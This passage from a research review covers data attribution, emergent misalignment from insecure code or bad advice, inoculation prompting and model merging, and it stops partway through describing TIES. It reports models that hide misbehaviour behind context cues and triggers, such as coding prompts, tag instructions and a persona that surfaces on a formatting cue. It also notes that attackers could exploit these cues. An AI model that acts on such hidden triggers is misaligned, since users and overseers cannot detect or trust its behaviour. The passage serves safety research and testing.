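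Random reshuffling can average this effect out over a long training run, but what remains may still exceed the differences researchers want to measure. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders of each. The average losses of the two mixtures differed by less than 0.002. Comparing one run of each would have reversed their ranking 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% at the highest. By the paper's formula for statistical power, detecting the difference reliably would take about 8 runs per mixture at the lowest rate and more than 170 at the highest.

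Training order matters when checking attribution scores by retraining. If removing a small group of documents also changes the order of the remaining ones, a single retrained model may differ from the original mostly because of the new order. MAGIC avoids this problem by fixing the order, but its scores then apply only to that order.

### Data that help early and harm later

The formula for two steps applies close to the starting weights, but over a whole training run the same example can switch from helping to harming. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes stagewise attribution, which tracks an example's influence throughout training.

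Ordinary influence functions assume that training has reached a single minimum, so they suit intermediate checkpoints badly. Lee, Smith and colleagues instead sample many sets of weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with a low training loss, and record the loss on each example. The Bayesian influence of example i on example j is

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If the two losses rise and fall together, the influence is negative, so giving example i more weight would lower the loss on example j.

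They first applied this measure to a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats. While it was learning the first distinction, the "dog" example helped it learn "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the "dog" example increased the loss on "sparrow".

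Retraining confirmed the pattern. In one test, Lee, Smith and colleagues removed "dog" for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data and measured the loss on "cat" during that window. Removing "dog" raised the loss most around pass 3,000 and lowered it most around pass 6,000, so the example helped with "cat" at the first point and hurt at the second.

The changes are concentrated at transitions between stages. Suppose that a share p of the sampled weights already uses a new solution and the rest still uses the old one. Let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the difference between example i's average loss under the two solutions. The mixture of solutions then adds

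$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance. This term is largest when p is ½. It makes example i helpful to example j if the new solution improves both, and harmful if it improves one at the expense of the other.

Lee, Smith and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Very early in training, learning either symbol in a pair, such as an opening and closing bracket, helped the model learn the other, but this influence soon became negative. For induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the influence between relevant tokens grew until about training step 30,000 and then declined.

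They also tested whether timing changes what a model learns. In a transformer with three million weights, they made induction tokens count four times as much during one 500-step window. Early windows delayed the ability or prevented it from forming stably. A window starting at step 2,000 had little effect, and those starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 sped it up, with the relevant circuit forming as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so timing explains the difference, although other starting weights might shift the critical windows.

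Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only safe text before that. Starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models with ordinary sampling, but starting at 0% was best with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to be harmful. A later start also means less safety data in total, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

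### Why the final weights are not enough

An influence function evaluated at the final weights uses one gradient for each example and one Hessian for the whole dataset. The formula does not include the step at which the model trained on an example, so the example gets the same score whether it came at the start of training or the end.

The final weights also come after the transitions. Once the model has fully adopted a new solution, p is 1 and the extra term in the covariance is zero, even for the examples that mattered most during the change. In the toy network, a score computed at the end of training would not show that "dog" had once helped with "sparrow".

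Methods that follow the whole training run, such as MAGIC, account for when each example appeared. But they usually report one total per example, and Lee, Smith and colleagues point out that opposite effects from different stages can cancel in that total. A total near zero may correctly predict that deleting an example throughout training changes little, even though deleting it from one stage would change a lot. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, 2024) addresses this by defining the effect of removing an example from one particular step. By this measure, data near the beginning and end of training had the greatest effect on the final model.

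### Alternating good and bad advice

The practical question for alignment is whether training on good data undoes the effects of earlier training on bad data or only hides them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion weights, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One series of runs trained on risky, safe and then risky answers, and another on safe, risky and then safe answers. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1, the minimum, and rank 32.

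At every 25th checkpoint, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model judge them. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

Misalignment rose sharply when training on risky advice began, and about 40 safe examples were enough to lower it again. In the bad–good–bad runs, it stayed low through the second bad phase. It looked as if the good phase had made the model resistant.

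The benefit depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the very rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second bad phase misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They conclude that emergent misalignment and its reversal are both brittle, surface-level effects that depend heavily on incidental properties of the data. They also found no signal in the adapter's weights that consistently coincided with the change in behaviour.

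The dependence on length is good evidence that the effects are brittle. The reversals are weaker evidence about how deep either change goes, because two opposing blocks also push the result back and forth in the one-weight example, where the most recent data dominate. A more direct test would compare how many bad examples it takes to misalign the model the first time and the second time. If it takes fewer the second time, the good phase has suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model learned. Mixing the good and bad answers in one run is a different intervention, because neither set comes last.

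### When a model changes its own training data

So far, the data were fixed in advance and only their order varied. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives rewards for them and trains on the results. Each update changes which answers it generates next, so training on one answer affects the final model both directly and by changing the later training data.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways of asking what would have happened without an experience. Replay removes its update and trains on the same later data. Intervention removes its update and lets the altered model collect new data. The two are related by

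$$\text{intervention effect} = \text{average replay effect} + \text{effect of the shift in future data}$$

Suppose an early experience raises the chance that a model tries a promising method in the next round from 50% to 80%. The model ends with 90% accuracy if it tries the method and 40% if it doesn't, but the early experience itself lowers final accuracy by 5 points for any given later data. Replay holds the later data fixed, so it gives an effect of −5 points. But expected accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35% = 75% with the experience and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% without it. The true effect is +10 points, because the change in later data adds 15 points.

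Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even in a two-round problem with two possible actions. Better replay scores cannot fix this in general, because two environments can give identical replay results for every possible sequence of data and still respond differently when the model changes.

The gap between replay and intervention is of order η² when the learning rate η is small and the model keeps trying every action with reasonable probability. If the model affects future data only through its own choice of actions, an analyst can also recover the true effect from logged data by reweighting each sequence by how much more or less likely the altered model would be to produce it. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed reward rule roughly meets this second condition, but training on conversations with users does not, because users may change what they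 ask in ways that the logs do not record.

### Auditing a pipeline with several stages

A developer may want to know which stage of training caused a behaviour. The simplest audit compares the model before and after the last stage. In the one-weight example, ten steps on example 1 move the weight from 0 to 0.65, and ten steps on example 2 then move it to −0.42. From this audit, the developer would attribute a change of −1.08 to the last stage. But the same ten steps on example 2, starting from 0, would have moved the weight by only −0.65. The rest of the change depends on where the earlier stage had left the weight.

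In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model and the model that training would have produced if it had skipped only that stage's updates. To estimate this without retraining, they take the change that each step made to the weights and carry it through all later steps. For plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian at that step. In the example, every later step multiplies the first stage's change of 0.65 by 0.9, so 0.23 remains after ten steps. This matches the actual effect, since skipping the first stage would leave the weight at −0.65 instead of −0.42.

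The two stages' estimated effects, +0.23 and −1.08, sum to −0.85, about twice the actual change of −0.42, so they can't be read as shares of that change. The method also adds up the estimated effects of the steps within a stage, so it ignores interactions between them. Zhang, Du and colleagues still used it to identify stages that had taught image classifiers and a toxicity detector to rely on misleading cues. It requires a record of the whole training path, which someone auditing only the last stage does not have.

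The final model retains some traces of its history. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), simple classifiers could identify, from the activations of a model fine-tuned in six stages, which stage had covered a given piece of information. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same two sources in opposite orders and could tell which was which in 92% of cases. That test used one training step per source and required both sources and both models, and the trace faded with further training. Knowing the order of the stages also does not show how the model would have turned out without one of them.

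To assign credit to an early stage, a developer needs either saved checkpoints, the order of the data and the optimizer's state, or a smaller pipeline that can be rerun without that stage. If a later stage uses reinforcement learning, the model must generate new answers during the rerun. The old answers came from a model that had been through the omitted stage, so training on them would bring back part of that stage's influence.

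## Whether good data cancels bad data

If every bad training example added a fixed amount to a model's misbehaviour and every good example subtracted a fixed amount, a developer could repair a bad dataset by mixing in enough good data, and the repair would hold for every kind of prompt. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this because the bad examples that cause it affect answers on many unrelated subjects.

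### Insecure code mixed with helpful chat

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from the original experiment on emergent misalignment, mixed with ordinary user requests and helpful, harmless answers from GPT-4.1. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, with at least three training runs for each share.

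They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. They did this with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. This coding prompt resembles the insecure-code data but contains no harmful request, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

| Insecure code in the mixture | Prompt | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
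|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 90% | Coding | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Good data suppressed misbehaviour extremely well on ordinary prompts, even when it made up only a tenth of the mixture, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the prompt resembled the bad data. When 10% of the mixture was insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts but gave some to coding prompts. Even 5% insecure code was enough to produce some misaligned answers to coding prompts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The misbehaviour is still broad, because coding prompts bring out harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

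They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a beginner.

Good data that closely resembles the bad data can also leave a cue that triggers misaligned answers. In another experiment, all the training data was recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a remark about being bored mentioned a fishing trip. Misalignment was less clearly tied to the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

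### Dose-response curves

With the coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but far from proportionally. Cutting the share from 90% to 20% lowered the rate by only about a tenth in GPT-4o and about a quarter in GPT-4.1. If the rate had been proportional to the share, it would have fallen to 5.6% and 9.6%, respectively.

The curves for single questions were less regular. When a user offered to fulfil the model's one wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. For other questions, the rate stayed low up to a threshold and then jumped. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check the peaks, and the confidence intervals at the highest and lowest points did not overlap.

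Effects that add in log-odds can produce a threshold, as in the example with 11 training examples, but not a peak. If the examples within each dataset were interchangeable and their effects added on any order-preserving scale, replacing good examples with bad ones would always move the rate in the same direction. Dubiński and colleagues do not explain the peaks, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

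Other experiments show that small shares of bad data can matter. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's technical performance and safety dropped sharply when 10% of its fine-tuning data were incorrect. This seems to conflict with the near-zero rates on ordinary prompts in the insecure-code experiment, possibly because the model has few cues for telling correct from incorrect answers on the same subject, so the bad behaviour spreads more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that an internal feature associated with toxic personas became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, so tracking this feature might help identify suspicious datasets.

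How harmful training examples look is a poor guide to how much misalignment they cause. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on bad medical advice made Qwen2.5-32B more broadly misaligned than training on extreme-sports advice that was more openly dangerous, though this result comes from a single seed.

### Learning when to misbehave

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data makes a model more likely to misbehave in general and also teaches it to misbehave in contexts like those of the bad examples. Good data from other contexts can reverse the general effect without removing the context-specific one.

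In an invented example, a model's log-odds of misbehaving are u on ordinary prompts and u + c on coding prompts. At the start, u is −6 and c is 0, so the model misbehaves in 0.2% of answers to either kind of prompt. Training on a bad coding example raises u + c, and gradient descent splits the increase equally between u and c. If training on only bad coding examples brings the misbehaviour rate on coding prompts to 65%, u and c have each risen by 3.3, and the rate on ordinary prompts is 6%.

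If we now add enough good chat examples to hold u at −6, the bad examples can push up u + c only by raising c. If training again continues until the rate on coding prompts is 65%, c reaches 6.6, twice its earlier value, while the rate on ordinary prompts stays at 0.2%. The good data have made the misbehaviour more dependent on context, because they hold down u but contain no coding prompts that would hold down c.

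In this model, c is an interaction between the training data and the prompt's context. A single total of good and bad influence cannot represent c, since the same mixture is safe in one context and unsafe in the other. Attribution has the same problem, because the insecure code will score close to zero and look harmless if an analyst scores it by its effect on ordinary prompts in the mixed model.

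The interaction remains when misalignment is measured in log-odds. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone, which gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts with coding cues. With 10% good data in the mixture, the log-odds of a misaligned answer are lower by at least 4.1 on ordinary prompts but by only 1.7 on prompts with coding cues. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, possibly with different coding cues.

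Training on good data after bad data can reduce misalignment that depends on the prompt much further. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and 0.1% of the time with ordinary prompts.

### Semantic containment

The models in these mixtures could learn the boundary by comparing good and bad examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether this comparison is necessary by fine-tuning three open models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags.

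| Model | Misaligned without the tag instruction | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Models trained on the same advice without tags gave misaligned answers 9.5–23.5% of the time. A distinctive marker in the training prompts was therefore enough to confine nearly all the misaligned answers to prompts with that marker. Adding good medical data without tags changed little. The rates were then 0.2–0.5% without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it.

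Saxena's conclusion that mixing in good data plays no role in creating the boundary is too strong as a general claim. When the models were trained on bad financial advice and no good data, they gave misaligned answers 6–16% of the time even without the tag instruction, so good data could have helped. Saxena suggests that financial concepts overlap more with general knowledge, which makes the behaviour harder to contain. The insecure-code results fit this explanation, since a coding context is a less distinctive marker than an unusual instruction.

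The marker did not have to match exactly. Two paraphrases of the tag instruction still produced misaligned answers 10–11% of the time in Qwen. In another run, Saxena trained the model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". A test prompt with "quacks" instead of "looks" raised the rate of misaligned answers from 17.5% to 23.8%. He argues that the models respond to the marker's meaning, but the variants share words with the original, so these tests do not fully separate meaning from wording.

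### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

If misbehaviour can become tied to a context, a developer may be able to choose that context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the bad examples in the training data but added a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested the models without this prompt. The method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow task.

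A simpler experiment shows how much the prompt changes an example's effect. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered ordinary prompts in French, so the same Spanish answers had almost no effect on those prompts.

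Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. The gradient of the loss supports this. If the model gives probability p to the next token of a training answer, the gradient pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. A prompt that raises p from 0.05 to 0.80 reduces this push from 0.95 to 0.20.

If this explanation is right, a prompt that brings out the behaviour more strongly should also inoculate against it better. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects across four settings.

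Part of the benefit may have a different cause. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Saxena's tags had this effect too, but Tan and colleagues saw no benefit from an irrelevant string of characters when they trained on insecure code. Arbitrary prompts sometimes confine a trait to contexts with the prompt, but it is unclear when.

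### Later tests of inoculation

Inoculation prompting has worked fairly well for reducing unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts, but much less well for removing it. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that inoculated models could become misaligned when told "You write secure code." In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. On average, 1.2% of answers were misaligned with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

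Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts can also bring the behaviour back. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even stronger reversal in models trained on 90 harmless personal facts that match Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When the test prompt included the formatting instruction used for those facts, these models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the test prompt lowered this to zero. But when they used that sentence as the inoculation prompt during training, the rate at test time was near zero without the sentence in most runs, and almost 100% with it. No change of scale can remove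 this interaction, because the sentence lowers the rate in one model and raises it in the other.

The triggers are hard to predict from their wording. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the Hitler persona, and some prompts produced it in up to 90% of answers in one training run and never in another. Kwon and colleagues predicted the triggers better by measuring how similar the model's internal activations just before an answer were to those on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' texts. Their results are correlational, and the method requires access to the activations and the training context.

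Inoculation has had its largest practical success in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production setting. Anthropic has also started to use the technique in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own answers, including their written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, in models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training answers lowered it from 6.3% to 3.1%.

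The prompt may also need to be more specific in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts worked well for Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the best results in supervised fine-tuning came from prompts that describe the exact misbehaviour. To write such a prompt, the developer must know in advance what the bad data will teach.

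The method is also unreliable for behaviours that no prompt can bring out, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to produce it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) handled such cases better by temporarily attaching a small set of weights already trained to show the behaviour. This also created fewer surprising triggers, although the size of its average advantage is uncertain. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculating models against agreeing with users' false claims rarely led them to give the correct answer instead. Wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the prompt can restore these traits, but often weakens the suppression of unwanted ones.

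*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found no measurable interference between the two methods, but this seems to be only weak evidence that their effects add. Inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in two models pretrained for alignment and one ordinary model. All three had almost the same rate before inoculation, so alignment pretraining had little effect on this measure for inoculation to interfere with.

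### Good data in the right context

The most useful evidence for choosing corrective data comes from experiments that swap good and bad answers in different contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models in six settings where most examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical language with harmful financial advice. About 3,750 training examples had both traits and an inoculation prompt. Another 1,250, including repeats, had only the wanted trait and varied ordinary prompts.

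They then exchanged some answers without changing the prompts. They measured leakage, the average strength of the unwanted trait (from 0 to 100) on prompts that do not ask for it. Leakage started at 22.4.

| Change to the training data | Answers changed | Change in leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers under ordinary prompts | 60 | +7.3 |
| | about 310 | +21.4 |
| | about 625 | +36.5 |
| Good answers under the inoculation prompt | about 188 | −0.7 |
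| | about 937 | −1.5 |
| | about 1,873 | −2.3 |

Sixty bad answers in the wrong context raised leakage about three times as much as 1,873 good answers in the inoculated context lowered it. The two changes also interacted. Making both of the largest changes together raised leakage by 29.7 points, less than the 34.2-point sum of their separate effects. The good answers lowered leakage by 2.3 points on their own and by 6.9 points when bad answers were also present under ordinary prompts, though these estimates are uncertain by several points.

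The good answers had a much larger effect on the prompt they were paired with. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones, the strength of the unwanted trait under that prompt was roughly proportional to the number of bad answers that remained. So within one context, good data offset bad data much as additivity predicts. In the insecure-code mixtures, the good data came from a different context, ordinary chat, and diluting the code with it barely lowered GPT-4o's rate on coding prompts.

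Developers should therefore match corrective data to the contexts of the suspected bad data. Good answers to coding requests are a better remedy for insecure code than the same number of friendly conversations. This advice fits the Gemini experiment, in which replacing the answers to 734 date prompts removed the model's doubt about the date. Filtering is also difficult when developers cannot tell which examples are bad, but a small set of reliably good ones can still help. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with varied ordinary prompts in the good 5% of their data and changed nothing else. Leakage fell from 80.5 to 44.7 for harmful financial advice, fell in four of the other five settings, and rose slightly in the last.

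### When a lower average is enough

Dilution can still be worthwhile, because many products rarely receive prompts that resemble the bad data. If 2% of a chatbot's prompts contained coding cues, at most 0.8% of all its answers would be misaligned at GPT-4o's rates for the 20% mixture. At the earlier rates for insecure code alone, 20% and 65%, the figure would be 20.9%. This is an improvement for a developer who cares about the average harm to users, and Dubiński and colleagues agree that such interventions may be beneficial.

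If 80% of a coding assistant's prompts contained such cues, training on the same mixture would make about 18% of its answers misaligned. The average is also a poor guide to the risk from deliberate misuse, since an attacker who finds the cue can put it in every prompt, and to the risk in tasks where one bad action could do serious harm.

### Telling cancellation from concealment

If a model rarely shows the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, the good data may have cancelled that behaviour or tied it to a context the test leaves out. To tell these apart, a safety test has to vary the context while keeping the underlying question the same. It should add the subject, format and typical wording of the suspected training data, one at a time and together. For inoculated models, it should also include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and instructions with the opposite meaning.

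The test also needs control models, because a cue might cause bad answers by itself. The same prompts should be given to the original model and to one fine-tuned on good answers to the same training requests. If only the model trained on bad data misbehaves when the cue is present, the good data have concealed the behaviour. If it misbehaves no more often than the controls with any of the cues, cancellation is more plausible, though an untested cue could still bring the behaviour back.

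A developer who can retrain the model should also vary the good data. One series of runs would add good answers in the suspected context, and another would add the same number in unrelated contexts. If only the first series lowers the rate of misbehaviour on prompts with the cue, it depends on that context. Every run should use the same number of bad examples, because replacing bad examples with good ones would change both amounts. Each series should be repeated with several seeds, since triggers can differ from run to run.

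Researchers should report results for each question and each kind of misbehaviour, as well as on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly across eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. Small tests can also miss rare failures. If none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%.

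## Whether merged updates interfere, and whether tests can see it

A safety test can miss bad behaviour that appears only in contexts like those of the bad training data. Tests of merged models can similarly miss interference between two fine-tuning updates, because how much the updates seem to interfere depends on the prompt and even on its formatting. Developers often check merged models with benchmarks in a single format.

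### The interaction ratio

Zhu and colleagues measured interference in the outputs of merged models. They fine-tuned separate copies of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe answers, with 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. They then rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, because a short vector changes the model less and can look additive for that reason alone.

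For each pair of task vectors, they built the models θ<sub>0</sub> + ατ<sub>A</sub> + βτ<sub>B</sub>, with α and β each taking seven values from 0 to 1.2. Of these 49 models, 36 contain both updates. The other 13 contain one update or neither, and their logits for the first token of the answer supply the additive prediction:

$$\ell_{\text{add}}(\alpha,\beta) = \ell(\alpha,0) + \ell(0,\beta) - \ell(0,0)$$

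In terms of probabilities, this means multiplying each token's probabilities under the two single updates, dividing by its probability under the original model, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose only two first tokens are possible and the original model gives each 50%. Update A alone raises one token's probability to 80%, and update B alone raises the same token's probability to 60%. Its odds are 1 in the original model, 4 with A and 1.5 with B. The additive prediction for the merged model is odds of 4 × 1.5 / 1 = 6, or a probability of 86%. If the merged model gives the token 80% instead, the updates have interacted.

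Zhu and colleagues measure the size of this gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They divide it by the distance between the merged model and the original to get the interaction ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average JSD(merged, predicted)}}{\text{average JSD(merged, original)}}$$

The averages run over 60 prompts and the 36 merged models. In the example, R is 0.0029/0.0507, or 5.7%. R excludes each update's own curvature.

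Two comparisons help interpret the ratio. A code update merged with a random direction of the same length had a ratio of 0.1–0.5%. Two code updates from different seeds had a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, although they teach the same skill. A high ratio can therefore mean that two updates overlap rather than conflict.

### Which pairs interfere, and on which prompts

The results compare two pairs that share the same code update:

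| Prompts | Updates merged | Distance from prediction | Distance from original | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code and mathematics | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | Code and safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Instructions | Code and mathematics | 0.0011 | 0.063 | 1.7% |
| Instructions | Code and safety | 0.0163 | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Mathematics | Code and mathematics | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
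| Mathematics | Code and safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |

Code and safety interfered more than code and mathematics by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. On mathematics prompts, the code-safety merge was 2.4 times as far from its additive prediction as the code-mathematics merge, but it had also moved 2.3 times as far from the original model, so the two ratios were nearly equal. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference answers to public mathematics problems instead of first tokens, the pairs differed on mathematics too, by 1.9 points.

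The difference also showed up in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in a model trained with full fine-tuning. It ranged from 4.4 to 9.5 points on code prompts and from 3.0 to 10.6 on instructions.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict interference. Before training new updates for summarisation and translation, they recorded a prediction that each would interfere more with safety or instructions than with mathematics. All eight comparisons between pairs matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt. The pairs share updates, however, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be. There are only 12 possible ways to assign the original tasks to the predicted groups, so a perfect score has a probability of 1/12, or 0.083, by chance. The predicted ordering held in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and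 summarisation prompts, but in only four on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

### The same prompts in different templates

The most striking result comes from changing only the format. Zhu and colleagues took 60 public code prompts and measured the difference between the two pairs three times:

| Format of the same 60 prompts | Code and safety minus code and mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw text | +6.9 points |
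| Instruction template used in fine-tuning | +0.3 points |
| Chat template not used in fine-tuning | +12.5 points |

The chat template nearly doubled the difference, although they had predicted that it would also hide it. The size of the difference therefore depends on whether the template appeared in fine-tuning, not on whether the prompt looks like a conversation.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a companion study by the first author alone, traces the collapse to the ratio's denominator, the distance between the merged model and the original. Inside the training template, this distance rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the absolute interaction did not shrink. If the interaction stayed at 0.002, the ratio would fall from 8% to 0.6%. A likely reason is that fine-tuning taught the updated models how to begin an answer in this template, which the original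 model never learned. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, but a meaningless prefix of similar length did not.

A benchmark in the training format can therefore pass a merge whose updates still interfere. The template pushes both updates towards the same well-practised way of answering, and an interaction of unchanged size looks negligible next to that push. When a user pastes in bare code, or a product wraps requests in another template, the departure from the sum of the two updates is larger relative to the total change.

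Running the generated code did not reveal the interference either. Zhu and colleagues applied the formula for c<sub>12</sub> to the share of problems solved on two public sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The two pairs differed by 4.1 points on one set and 0.1 on the other, and both results are compatible with no difference. The tests may have been too coarse, or the interference may have hardly affected whether the code worked. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merges on raw prompts of the kind users will send, alongside a comparison pair, and using benchmarks only to decide whether the model is good enough to release.

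Zhu found that the ratio inside the same template rose from 0.003 with two task vectors to 0.82 with six, so the template does not always make a merge look cleaner.

### Merges that fail without interacting

A low interaction ratio also doesn't guarantee a working model. To find out whether interactions cause merges to fail, Zhu computed the interaction in the model's activations at each layer,

$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

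where h<sub>AB</sub> is the activation in the merged model, h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are the activations with each update alone, and h<sub>0</sub> is the original activation. This is c<sub>12</sub> again, with activations in place of behaviour. Subtracting I while the model runs makes the activations at that layer exactly additive.

In a merge of code and safety updates that still worked, removing the interaction eliminated about 19% of the interference in the outputs, averaged over five layers. Removing it from an early layer had no effect because the later layers rebuilt it almost exactly. In merges that had lost their skills, removing the interaction restored almost none of the lost performance. A small model's code score did not change, and a 7-billion-parameter model regained at most 4% of what it had lost. The model remained broken even when Zhu forced the activations to stay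 additive at every position.

The damage in these merges therefore came from the sum of the separate effects. Two updates can each change a model by a tolerable amount and together change it too much, even if they do not interact. When effects add up, a developer can predict the result of a merge but still has to check whether that result is acceptable.

The interaction ratio was also useless for choosing between merging methods in these cases. It was almost the same for all four methods when measured against a common prediction, although their performance differed greatly. Zhu ranked them correctly by comparing the merged model's internal activations with those of the specialists. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues define interference similarly in *Resolving Interference (RI)*, as the drift of the merged model's representations from those of its source models. Because this definition includes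 damage from the sum of the updates as well as from their interactions, it is a better guide to quality but cannot be used to test additivity.

### Methods for reducing interference

Most corrections act on the weights before merging, and each assumes something different about where interference comes from.

TIES, introduced by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Ties-Merging*, assumes that small weight changes are redundant and that interference occurs where updates push the same weight in opposite directions. It has three steps:

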